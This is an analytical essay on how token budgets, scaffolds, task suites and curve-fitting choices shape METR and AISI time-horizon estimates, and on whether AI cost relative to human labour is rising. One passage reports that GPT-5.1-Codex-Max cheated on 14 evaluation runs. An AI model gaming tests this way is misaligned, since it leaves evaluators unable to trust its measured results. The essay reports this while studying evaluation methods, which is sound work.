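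Suppose that every run on a task is an independent draw with the same chance of success p. Retrying each failure once raises the success rate from p to 1 − (1 − p)², which reaches 50% when p is about 29%. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, p is 29% at 2.4 times the original horizon, so the 3.1-hour horizon would become 7.5 hours with the same token budget per run.

That is an extreme case, because models fail some tasks every time. Near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. If GPT-5.3 Codex's tasks split the same way, and it solved the mixed third half the time, second tries would raise its success rate on three-hour tasks from 50% to 58% and its horizon to about 4.3 hours. Between these two cases, retries alone would account for a quarter to nearly three quarters of the rise to 10.5 hours on a logarithmic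 scale. Running every task again with ten million tokens and recording when each success came would have separated the two effects.

A different weakness in AISI's results is that the longest tasks do not always need the most tokens. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of its tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within a cap of 2.5 million tokens. That is at most about 0.3 million tokens per human hour, a fifth of the rate for The Last Ones. Any remaining failures under the cap were on shorter tasks. The power law describes an average over many tasks and models, and six tasks can easily depart from it. Expert estimates of those tasks' lengths may also be too high, since AISI timed people on only a few of them.

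### METR's budgets

METR tries to give each model enough tokens that more would hardly help. According to its results page, researchers first try a new model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run all the test tasks and, afterwards, check whether the model's budget was sufficient. Claude Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million.

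METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, a budget of 32 million tokens, which it described as its highest so far. METR's scaffold asks a model for several possible actions at each step. OpenAI's interface for this model had no setting for requesting several replies at once, so the scaffold used more tokens for each action. Part of the budget increase covered this extra use, and a budget of 32 million tokens for one model therefore does not necessarily allow more work than 16 million does for another.

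METR plots each model's 50% horizon at successive token cut-offs to check for a plateau. The horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose only modestly beyond five million tokens and ended at 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR concluded that the models on the chart were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets.

The chart also shows that models respond to their budgets. Some curves jump shortly before the end because the scaffold reminds a model to submit its solution when its tokens are running low. Some of those models presumably had a workable solution earlier and kept polishing it, so a late jump can reflect the reminder more than a need for tokens. With a smaller budget, a model would have received the reminder sooner and perhaps submitted sooner. The flat part is also ambiguous, since some runs may have ended early because the model gave up, as o1 often did.

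For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the scoring of cheating runs and the choice of tasks affected the estimated horizon more than the last 27 million tokens did. METR counted 14 runs as failures because the model had cheated. Counting them as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours and 50 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks would have raised it to 3 hours and 28 minutes, and making both changes would have raised it to about 5 hours and 15 minutes. All three values lie within the original 95% interval of 1 hour and 15 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes.

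METR's plateau and AISI's steep gains are compatible. AISI's comparison starts at 2.5 million tokens, below the point at which METR's curve levelled off, and the models differ. In the worked example, raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens adds about a quarter to the measured horizon of a model whose horizon with an unlimited budget is three hours, taking it from 2.3 hours to 2.9. For a model whose horizon with an unlimited budget is 20 hours, the same increase more than doubles the measured horizon, from 5.6 hours to 12.8. A budget that was ample for one model may therefore be too small for its successor, and evaluators have to check the budget again for each new model. AISI is working on a similar check, which it calls a "minimum informative budget", in which the evaluator raises the budget until the hardest tasks a model can solve stop getting harder.

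### METR's scaffolds against commercial ones

Critics have asked whether METR's general-purpose scaffolds limit models' performance. Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and each company tunes its agent to its own models. METR (2026) tested the critics' concern on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite with one model from each company.

METR usually uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop, much like the Modular scaffold of the original study. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the best one. Codex, a commercial scaffold, is a simple loop like ReAct with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code, also commercial, has a simple main loop but can start helper agents to search the code or plan. Both come with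 far more elaborate instructions than METR's scaffolds, for example to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

To compare two scaffolds, METR repeatedly resampled its data and recalculated both time horizons. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of the samples, nearly a tie with ReAct. With GPT-5, Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples. This favors Triframe, METR's own scaffold, but the difference is not statistically significant.

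METR found a larger gap in its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a 50% horizon of less than an hour with the Codex scaffold and 2 hours and 42 minutes with its own. The ratio of nearly three is approximate because the two sets of tasks were not identical. The gap is surprising because OpenAI built the model for coding and supplied the Codex scaffold itself. METR suspects that Codex suits a slightly different way of working from the one METR's tasks require.

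The transcripts support this explanation. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed a four-step plan to the end, identified the solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway. In one task that limited how often the agent could query a function, Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in a script that did not print the answers. People usually use these products interactively and can step in when this happens, but nobody steps in during METR's tests.

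METR also considered whether the commercial scaffolds had needed more tokens. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary horizon barely changed. METR thought more insistent instructions not to give up might still have helped moderately, and that GPT-5-Codex might do better in Codex than GPT-5 did, though probably not by more than a factor of two.

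Preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. It therefore makes sense for METR to choose a scaffold for each model, even though the scaffold then varies along the trend line. This variation probably has little effect on the trend. When METR (2026) moved to the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, it also changed the software that runs its evaluations, and most of the new estimates stayed within the old confidence intervals. These findings apply to self-contained software tasks, and Akata's experiments on scientific tasks suggest that the set-up can matter much more on other kinds of task.

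### When the tasks are too short

A larger budget can reveal a longer horizon only if the test contains tasks long enough to measure it. METR fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then estimates the length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. If a model solves every task, the fit keeps improving as the estimated horizon grows, so there is no best estimate. If it solves nearly every task, its few failures determine the estimate.

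METR considers measurements on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite reliable only up to 16 hours; no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. METR had made a related estimate for the earlier, 170-task suite when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours and 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR considers this a level the suite can legitimately measure, though no real agent with one attempt per task came close to it.

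Estimates become fragile near the limit, as with Claude Opus 4.6, whose measured horizon is about 12 hours. When METR (2026) recalculated that horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, in its note on modelling choices, it fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had never completed. On three others, its success rates were between 86% and 100%, up from between 25% and 50% for Opus 4.5.

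These successes seem to be genuine. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this kind of optimisation problem. But a handful of tasks changed the horizon by a factor of 1.7, as much as doubling the budget did in the cyber tests.

Errors in the estimated task lengths add to the problem. Tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimates that correcting for this might lower their 50% horizons by about 30%, but cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A METR researcher who helped design the method could not tell whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The published figure is 4 hours and 49 minutes, and the researcher's METR commentary gives a 95% interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. With errors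 this large, a modest gain from a larger budget would be hard to see in one model's horizon, although comparing the same runs at different cut-offs removes some of the noise.

AISI has reached the limit of its cyber tasks too. The longest takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI says that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are so high that horizons become "impossible to calculate". GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and the sixth on every attempt without it.

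This casts doubt on the 14-hour frontier horizon at 50 million tokens, which is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it. AISI used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme parameter values and so produces an estimate even when the data barely constrain one. Even a mild penalty can change the result considerably. When METR removed one it had used by mistake, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The 14-hour figure is good evidence that the larger budget raised the frontier horizon to about the length of the suite's longest tasks, but it gives little indication of how far beyond that the models could go.

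A low token cap makes horizons measurable again by causing failures, but the horizons then partly measure how efficiently a model uses tokens. In the worked example, a model that learned to do the same work with half the tokens would raise its 50% horizon from 1.9 to 3.0 hours under the 2.5-million-token cap. Its horizon with no cap would stay at eight hours, because it couldn't solve any new tasks.

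The alternative is to add longer tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did for METR's November 2026 suite. This raises both the ceiling and the number of tokens needed for a fair test. At a million tokens per human hour, the median run on a 40-hour task would need 40 million tokens, more than the 32 million METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's earlier checks for a plateau therefore cannot show what budget is enough for the longest new tasks.

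## Does the budget change the measured speed of progress?

A budget that is too small makes models look weaker, but it distorts the measured speed of progress only if it lowers some models' scores more than others'. This seems to happen on cyber tasks, where AISI found that the trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

### Errors in level and errors in slope

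Let h*(d) be the horizon that the best model at date d would have with unlimited tokens, and let m(d) be the fraction of it that remains under the evaluator's budget. The measured horizon h(d) is the product of the two, so their logarithms add:

log₂ h(d) = log₂ h*(d) + log₂ m(d)

If m is one half for every model, each point on the plot drops by one doubling and the trend line keeps its slope. If m shrinks from one model to the next, the line is too flat as well as too low, and the forecast error grows with the distance to the target.

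The capped-task example from the previous section shows how m can shrink. Suppose the unlimited horizon doubles every four months, growing from 2 to 8 hours in the first eight months and to 32 hours in the next eight.

| | No cap | 50 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 2 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.1 hours |
| After 8 months | 8 hours | 7.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
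| After 16 months | 32 hours | 20 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Doubling time, first 8 months | 4 months | 4.2 months | 11 months |
| Doubling time, next 8 months | 4 months | 5.6 months | 27 months |

With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the measured horizon doubles only 0.7 times in the first eight months instead of twice, because m falls from 57% to 23%. It then nearly stops growing as it approaches the 2.5-hour ceiling that this cap imposes. The larger cap has little effect at first, but it also starts to flatten the trend once horizons reach 20 hours. Holding the budget constant therefore makes results comparable but can still distort the slope.

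Real trends under a low cap may not flatten like this, because newer models also use fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that output tokens on capture-the-flag tasks fell by 60% a year. If total token needs in the example fell at the same rate, the horizon under the small cap would reach 2.9 hours after eight months, and the apparent doubling time would be six months instead of 11.

A low cap could even make progress look too fast if newer models needed less inference but were no more capable. Which effect is larger has to be measured. McFadyen and colleagues report that newer models start to succeed at smaller budgets and that, except on HealthBench, their scores then rise faster as the budget grows. Under a low cap, newer models benefit from the earlier start, but part of the faster rise is missed.

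### AISI's cyber trend at two budgets

AISI fits an exponential curve to the 80% horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Leaving out any one model produced estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

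The estimate fell by about 40% in three months. AISI describes this as an acceleration, but it doesn't give the start date of the November fit, so part of the change may come from fitting a different period.

The 4.7-month doubling time and the 60% figure cover different models and come from different methods, so dividing 4.7 by 1.6 does not show that cyber horizons double every 2.9 months at 50 million tokens. The 4.7 months cover models from late 2024 to early 2026, before Mythos Preview, while the 60% applies only to models released in the year before AISI's later analysis. The 4.7-month estimate came from runs with a real cap, whereas the comparison of budgets applied cut-offs to longer runs.

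The low-cap doubling time over that last year was probably shorter than 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens, and by April 2026 the frontier was at roughly two hours. That is nearly three doublings in seven months. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time, however, in which case the frontier grew more slowly. If the low-cap doubling time for the year was 3.5 months, the doubling time at 50 million tokens would be 2.2 months.

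A steeper trend at the larger budget means that the benefit of extra tokens grew during the year. At the end of the year, the frontier horizon was about seven times as long with 50 million tokens as with 2.5 million, a difference of 2.8 doublings. If the horizon at the lower cap doubled every 4.7 months, it went through 2.6 doublings over the year, and the horizon at the higher cap went through 60% more, or 1.5 extra doublings. A year earlier, the same increase in budget would therefore have lengthened the horizon by only about 1.3 doublings, a factor of 2.4. If the doubling time at the lower cap was 3.5 months, the factor would have been 1.7.

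The 60% figure is uncertain because it depends on few models and because the frontier's 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens is longer than any task in the suite. In the calculation above, halving that horizon to 7 hours would reduce the steepening to about 20%, and doubling it to 28 would raise the steepening to about 100%. The same changes would have less effect on a line fitted through several models. It is more certain that the larger budget steepens the trend than by how much, since newer models also gained more from extra tokens on FrontierMath and TerminalBench.

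The budget is unlikely to affect measured progress equally for every kind of work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI agents on Cybench, which tests offensive security skills, and BOTS v1, which tests defensive ones. Success on Cybench rose with spending, though far from uniformly. On BOTS v1, higher spending brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest score at a lower cost than some runs that did worse. A spending cap within the tested range would have little effect on a trend in defensive skills.

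AISI supports its 4.7-month estimate by pointing to METR's software tasks, where it calculates that 80% horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. But METR gave recent models several times as many tokens as AISI did. If cyber horizons grow faster at larger budgets, the two trends may agree partly because AISI used a smaller budget.

### When evaluators raise the budget

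Evaluators may also raise budgets over the years, and part of the measured growth then comes from the extra tokens. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of the horizon, the percentage by which it grows when the budget grows by 1%. An average elasticity follows from AISI's frontier estimates of 2 and 14 hours:

ε = ln(14/2) / ln(50/2.5) = 1.95/3.00 ≈ 0.65

For the recent model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to four hours, the elasticity of horizon with respect to budget is 0.60. At an elasticity of 0.65, a tenfold budget multiplies the same model's horizon by 10^0.65, or about 4.5, which is 2.2 doublings.

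If budgets grow by a factor R over T months, the measured doubling time D′ follows from

1/D′ = 1/D + ε · log₂(R)/T

where D is the doubling time at a constant budget. The table shows the result when budgets rise tenfold over two years and D is seven months.

| Elasticity | Horizon multiplied by | Added doublings | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 7.0 months |
| 0.17 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 6.0 months |
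| 0.65 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 months |
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.6 months |

The elasticity is 0 for a model on its plateau. The value 0.17 comes from the capped-task example, for a model whose horizon would be three hours with an unlimited budget, when its actual budget rises from 8 to 32 million tokens. The elasticity would be 1 if tokens were the only limit and the number needed grew in proportion to task length.

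The elasticity of 0.65 is therefore specific to AISI's frontier models, its cyber tasks and budgets between 2.5 and 50 million tokens. It would be far too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on METR's tasks, where the horizon rose only modestly beyond five million tokens. It would also be too high for older models. The 2.4-fold gain inferred for AISI's frontier models a year earlier corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.3, at which a tenfold increase in budget doubles the horizon.

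Because elasticities differ between models, the correction for a rising budget depends on which model an evaluator reruns. Suppose the older model has an elasticity of 0.3 and the newer one has an elasticity of 0.65, and the newer model was tested with ten times the budget. Rerunning the older model with the larger budget removes one doubling from the measured growth, while rerunning the newer model with the smaller budget removes about two. Both results are correct because they describe growth at different levels of spending.

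A rising token budget does not bias an estimate of the horizons models would reach with unlimited tokens if every model either had enough tokens already or, like the 2023 version of GPT-4, would have gained little from more. The estimated trend is too steep only if a shortage of tokens limited the older models more than the newer ones.

The same formula gives the budget growth needed to explain a given acceleration. METR's headline doubling time fell from about seven months in the original study to the 3.6 months reported by Kinniment and colleagues, a difference of 1.6 extra doublings per year. To produce that difference on their own, budgets would have to grow almost sixfold every year at an elasticity of 0.65, and about 700-fold at 0.17. Rising budgets could thus explain a large acceleration in a test that gives models too few tokens, but could hardly do so in one that gives them enough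 to score near their plateaus.

### How large are the other errors?

METR's note on its modelling choices estimates how various corrections would change the 50% horizons of recent models. Expressed in doublings, they can be set beside the budget effect:

| Correction | Change in recent 50% horizons | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty that METR applied by mistake | up to −20% | up to −0.3 |
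| Fitting other reasonable curves | up to −35% | up to −0.6 |
| Allowing for noise in task lengths | about −30% (0 to −60%) | about −0.5 (0 to −1.3) |
| Leaving out public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6 only) | −40% | −0.7 |
| Capping task lengths at eight hours | −10% to −15% | about −0.2 |

According to METR, older models' 50% horizons generally changed less, so these corrections would flatten the trend. The corrections overlap, so their effects should not be added together. For example, once METR allowed for noise in task lengths, four different curves gave horizons for Opus 4.6 of between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

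The mistaken regularisation penalty kept the fitted success curves too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. Taking 0.3 doublings off the end of a two-year trend lengthens a four-month doubling time only to about 4.2 months. AISI's low cap reduced measured growth by about 1.5 doublings in a single year, if the low-cap doubling time was 4.7 months. Removing the penalty slows the measured trend, whereas raising a low cap speeds it up. This contrast applies to 50% horizons. AISI reports 80% horizons, which several of METR's corrections *raise*, so the direction of METR's corrections at 50% does not carry over to the cyber trend.

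Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis tested a different assumption in METR's curve, that a task's difficulty for an AI is a straight-line function of the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend but not turn downwards, and used the same one for all 26 AIs. The biggest changes were for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these models' new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The curves for the strongest models hardly changed.

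Those GPT-4-era models are the first points in a trend that starts in 2023, so moving them can change the slope. The overall pattern of steady growth is more robust, because it does not depend on reading the vertical axis literally as hours. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's horizons (R² = 0.996).

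ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis dealt with errors in the human timings and moved doubling times by less than 10%. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changed the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for the longest tasks are too short, and the newest models' horizons are too low. This error would grow with task length and make progress look too slow, as a tight token cap does.

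*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a study of how AI progress might speed itself up, takes METR's 131-day doubling time since 2023 as an input and gives METR's published 95% interval as 107 to 161 days. The upper end is 1.5 times the lower, a smaller gap than the factor of 1.6 between AISI's two budgets. Resampling the tasks or the models cannot reveal a budget effect, because every resample is drawn from the same runs, made under the same caps.

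The choice of tasks can affect the measured speed of progress about as much as the budget does. METR's change of task suite alone shortened its estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Task choice matters more for recent models because there are few very long tasks, and a low budget cap also distorts those models' results the most. Average scores also hide variation between tasks. AISI says newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a different selection could show faster or slower progress.

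### What would show that a change of slope is real?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence is the progress of Anthropic's models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Outsiders can check only part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

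The most direct way to test whether larger budgets explain an apparent acceleration is to run older and newer models on the same tasks over the same wide range of budgets. If the trend steepens at every budget, or among models whose scores have all stopped rising with budget, rising budgets cannot be the cause. If it steepens only at large budgets, newer models have become better at using extra tokens, which is real progress but only for users who pay for them. If the steepening disappears once the older models get the larger budget, the acceleration came from the evaluators' spending.

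*Beyond Success Rate* recommends paired comparisons, which apply lower cut-offs to a model's completed runs and so hold the model, the tasks and the random variation in each run constant. This method can only estimate results for budgets smaller than the one used, so evaluators also need long runs of older models while those models are still available. They also need some runs with an actual low cap, to check whether models behave differently when capped.

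A steeper trend should also hold when the tasks and models change. Adding tasks helps more here than adding runs. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one AI on one task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent, so a tenth attempt at a task usually adds little. Adding longer tasks carries a risk, because nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising at the same rate with human time beyond the current 30 hours. If it rises more slowly there, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement in ability could produce a large jump in the horizon.

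Even with the right budgets and tasks, the plot may have too few points to settle the shape of the trend. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The four fitted about equally well and agreed about the past, but differed sharply about the future. Forecasters who pick the most convenient starting date after seeing the results can also find a bend by chance. A stronger test is to fix the date of the supposed change and the faster doubling time in advance, then check whether that forecast or the old trend better predicts the scores of models not yet released. In spring 2026, AISI had only two models above its old trend, so it would take later releases tested at the same budgets to tell a one-time jump from a lasting change in slope.

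## Has the growth in time horizons been bought with rising spending?

The best models now cost far more to run on tasks near the limit of their ability than earlier models did on theirs. But those tasks are also much longer, so a person would charge more for them too. AI labor becomes less competitive only if its cost rises faster than the cost of the human work it replaces. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that this was probably happening. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in two replies that it was not. The later reply uses much more detailed data.

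### Ord's hourly costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord calculates an agent's cost per hour of human work by dividing the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon by that horizon. An agent that spends $30 on a task that takes people two hours costs $15 an hour, however quickly it works.

METR's total spending could not provide this figure, because METR sometimes spends many times more than a model needs to reach its plateau. Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots each model's time horizon against the cap on spending per task, with both axes logarithmic. If h(x) is the horizon under a cap of x dollars, then

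hourly cost = x / h(x)

On this chart, points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of 1. Human workers roughly follow such a line, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise steeply at first and then flatten.

Ord marks two points on each curve. At the sweet spot, the hourly cost is lowest and the elasticity of the horizon with respect to the spending cap is 1. Beyond it, each extra dollar lengthens the horizon by less than the average dollar before it. At the saturation point, the elasticity has fallen to 0.1, so the cap has to grow by 10% to lengthen the horizon by 1%. Ord acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

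| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute horizon | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour horizon | $120 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer | Lowest hourly cost | $120 |

These rates imply a cap of about $10 per task for GPT-5's 45-minute horizon and $240 for its two-hour horizon. The cap grows almost 25-fold while the horizon grows less than threefold, so the elasticity of the horizon with respect to the cap is about 0.3.

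Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spots and the saturation points, although the correlation at the sweet spots was weak. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable growth in inference spending drives part of METR's trend. If so, models will be impractically expensive when they first reach a given horizon, and practical use will lag increasingly far behind the trend.

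Ord also lists several weaknesses. The chart covers few models, and some curves jump just before the end. Ord judged the relationship by eye, without fitting trend lines or plotting hourly cost against release date. The prices for OpenAI's newer reasoning models were estimates based on o1, and Ord suspected the true costs were several times lower. A later METR chart supports that suspicion. It uses tokens instead of dollars, and the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others is smaller, though longer horizons still go with greater token use. Ord told one commenter that the data were enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

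The missing release dates matter because a correlation between horizon and cost does not show that cost has risen over time. METR added o3 to its results in April 2025 and Grok 4 in July, according to its update log, but Grok 4's hourly cost at its sweet spot is a hundredth of o3's.

### How much of a reasoning model's gain comes from longer reasoning?

Two months earlier, Ord had tried to separate two ways in which reasoning models improve on their predecessors (*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, 2025). Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems. This training may help a model make better use of the same number of tokens. It also teaches the model to benefit from much longer reasoning, which users pay for each time they run it.

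Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumed was its starting point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different reasoning lengths lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tokens. Ord extended that line down to the number of tokens the older model used. The gap there between the line and the older model's score is the gain at equal spending, and the rest of the improvement comes with longer reasoning.

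| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain with longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. The straight line is least reliable on OTIS Mock AIME, where scores approached the limits of the scale, but when Ord used S-shaped curves instead, longer reasoning still accounted for most of the gain.

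The shares do not measure how much the older model would have gained from 30 times as many tokens. That model had not learned to use them, so most of the gain needed both the training and the spending. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, from when Anthropic first introduced long reasoning. Ord notes that comparing successive generations of reasoning models would be more important, but outsiders cannot easily separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the other improvements in a new release.

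The newer model spent more than the older one to answer the same questions. A rising time horizon is harder to interpret because the tasks also get longer.

### Longer tasks or heavier spending?

Greenblatt (2026) argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that inference costs rise because models take on longer tasks, and may also rise because models spend more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from raising this cost ratio.

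Suppose a person costs $120 an hour and last year's model completed a one-hour task for $4, about 3% of what the person would cost. If this year's model completes a four-hour task for $16, spending per task has quadrupled but is still about 3% of the human cost, and another fourfold increase in task length need not make AI less competitive. If the four-hour task instead costs $160, the ratio has risen tenfold to 33%, and another tenfold rise would make the model more than three times as expensive as a person.

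Greenblatt expects a model's cost to grow roughly in proportion to task length until the model nears the limit of its ability, where further gains become much more expensive. Better models extend the range over which cost stays proportional. Greenblatt illustrated this with invented data and only suspected that most progress in 2025 had followed the pattern. One likely exception was the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where part of the advance was probably learning to use far more computation per problem effectively.

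This is consistent with AISI's finding that the number of tokens a task needs grows with human completion time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. If the exponent is 1 and token prices are constant, the cost ratio stays the same as tasks get longer. AISI's illustrations use a steeper relationship, which would make the ratio rise with task length.

A reader commenting on the post at Redwood Research suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons. Let C be the inference cost of a task at the horizon h, and let w be the human hourly wage. The cost ratio r and its doubling time are then

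r = C / (w · h)

1/Dᵣ = 1/D_C − 1/D_h

where D_C and D_h are the doubling times of the cost and the horizon, and the wage is constant. If horizons double every four months and costs every three, the cost ratio doubles once a year. Starting from 3%, it would take about five years to reach 100%. If costs and horizons double at the same speed, it never gets there.

Ord replied to Greenblatt that in the early parts of METR's curves, horizons grow even faster than proportionally with spending, some of them as the fifth power or faster. But the curves of successive OpenAI models cross, and o1 does better than o3 or GPT-5 at small token budgets. Ord also pointed out that even when a newer model is better at every budget, its sweet spot and saturation point can cost more per hour than the older model's.

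Greenblatt answered that METR's curves do not show the best performance available at each budget, because METR produced them by cutting off runs that had been given one large budget. GPT-5 often finished only when its budget was nearly gone, so its curve is too low at small budgets. Ord accepted this point, which weakens the evidence that newer models are worse at small budgets and makes the sweet spots unreliable as estimates of the cheapest way to use a model.

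### Cost ratios near the time horizon

Redwood Research published a fuller empirical reply later in 2026, based on METR's records of individual runs. For each run, Redwood multiplied the number of tokens by an average price per token and divided the result by the human cost of the same task. It then took the median ratio for successful runs on tasks whose length was between 0.79 and 1.29 times the model's 50% horizon.

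For current frontier models, that median is about 3%, and it shows no upward trend as horizons grow from minutes to hours. At Ord's human wage of $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 per hour of human work. Using a wider or narrower range of task lengths did not change the trend. Models also cost much less than humans near the 80% horizon, although o1-preview and o1 were notably expensive there.

The reply also calculates an "affordable" horizon, the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing for less than a set fraction of human cost. The chance at task length t is

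P(t) = p(t) · q(t)

where p(t) is the chance that the model succeeds and q(t) is the chance that a successful run stays under the cost limit. A separate logistic curve describes each.

For models released after 2024, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was capped at 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of human cost or not capped. At 80% reliability, it doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months. The reply concludes that a rising ratio of AI cost to human cost has not driven the growth in horizons. If companies chose to spend a larger share of human cost, horizons might rise above the current trend.

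### Why the two hourly costs differ

Ord calculates hourly cost by dividing the spending cap by the horizon, but most runs cost much less than the cap. In the Redwood data, GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, yet its measured horizon reached that range only when the cap exceeded $10.

The difference arises partly because METR uses one curve for tasks of every length, so a success on an eight-hour task can raise a two-hour horizon. As GPT-5's cap rose above $10, most of the further increase in its horizon came from successes on tasks of four to 16 hours. Ord's method therefore divides a cap large enough for those long tasks by a much shorter horizon. Across the models in the reply, this gave costs of $5 to $59 an hour, between 9 and 64 times the median hourly cost of successful runs near the horizon.

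Variation between runs would cause a similar gap even if longer tasks had no effect on the fit. In the earlier capped-task example, the median run needs one million tokens per human hour, and a cap of 50 million tokens gives a horizon of 7.5 hours. Dividing the cap by the horizon gives 6.7 million tokens per hour, almost seven times the median. The cap has to be that high because some runs need far more than the median.

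The hourly cost of an AI run depends heavily on the task length used in the calculation. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast episode recorded in September 2025, the METR researcher said METR had been using a limit of about eight million tokens, which on the longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as paying a suitable person. If those tasks take a person eight hours at $120 an hour, the limit cost at most $96. Dividing that by a two-hour horizon instead of eight hours gives up to $48 an hour, or 40% of the human wage. The $96 limit also suggests that Ord's figure for o3 is much too high, because $350 an hour at 1.5 hours implies a limit of $525.

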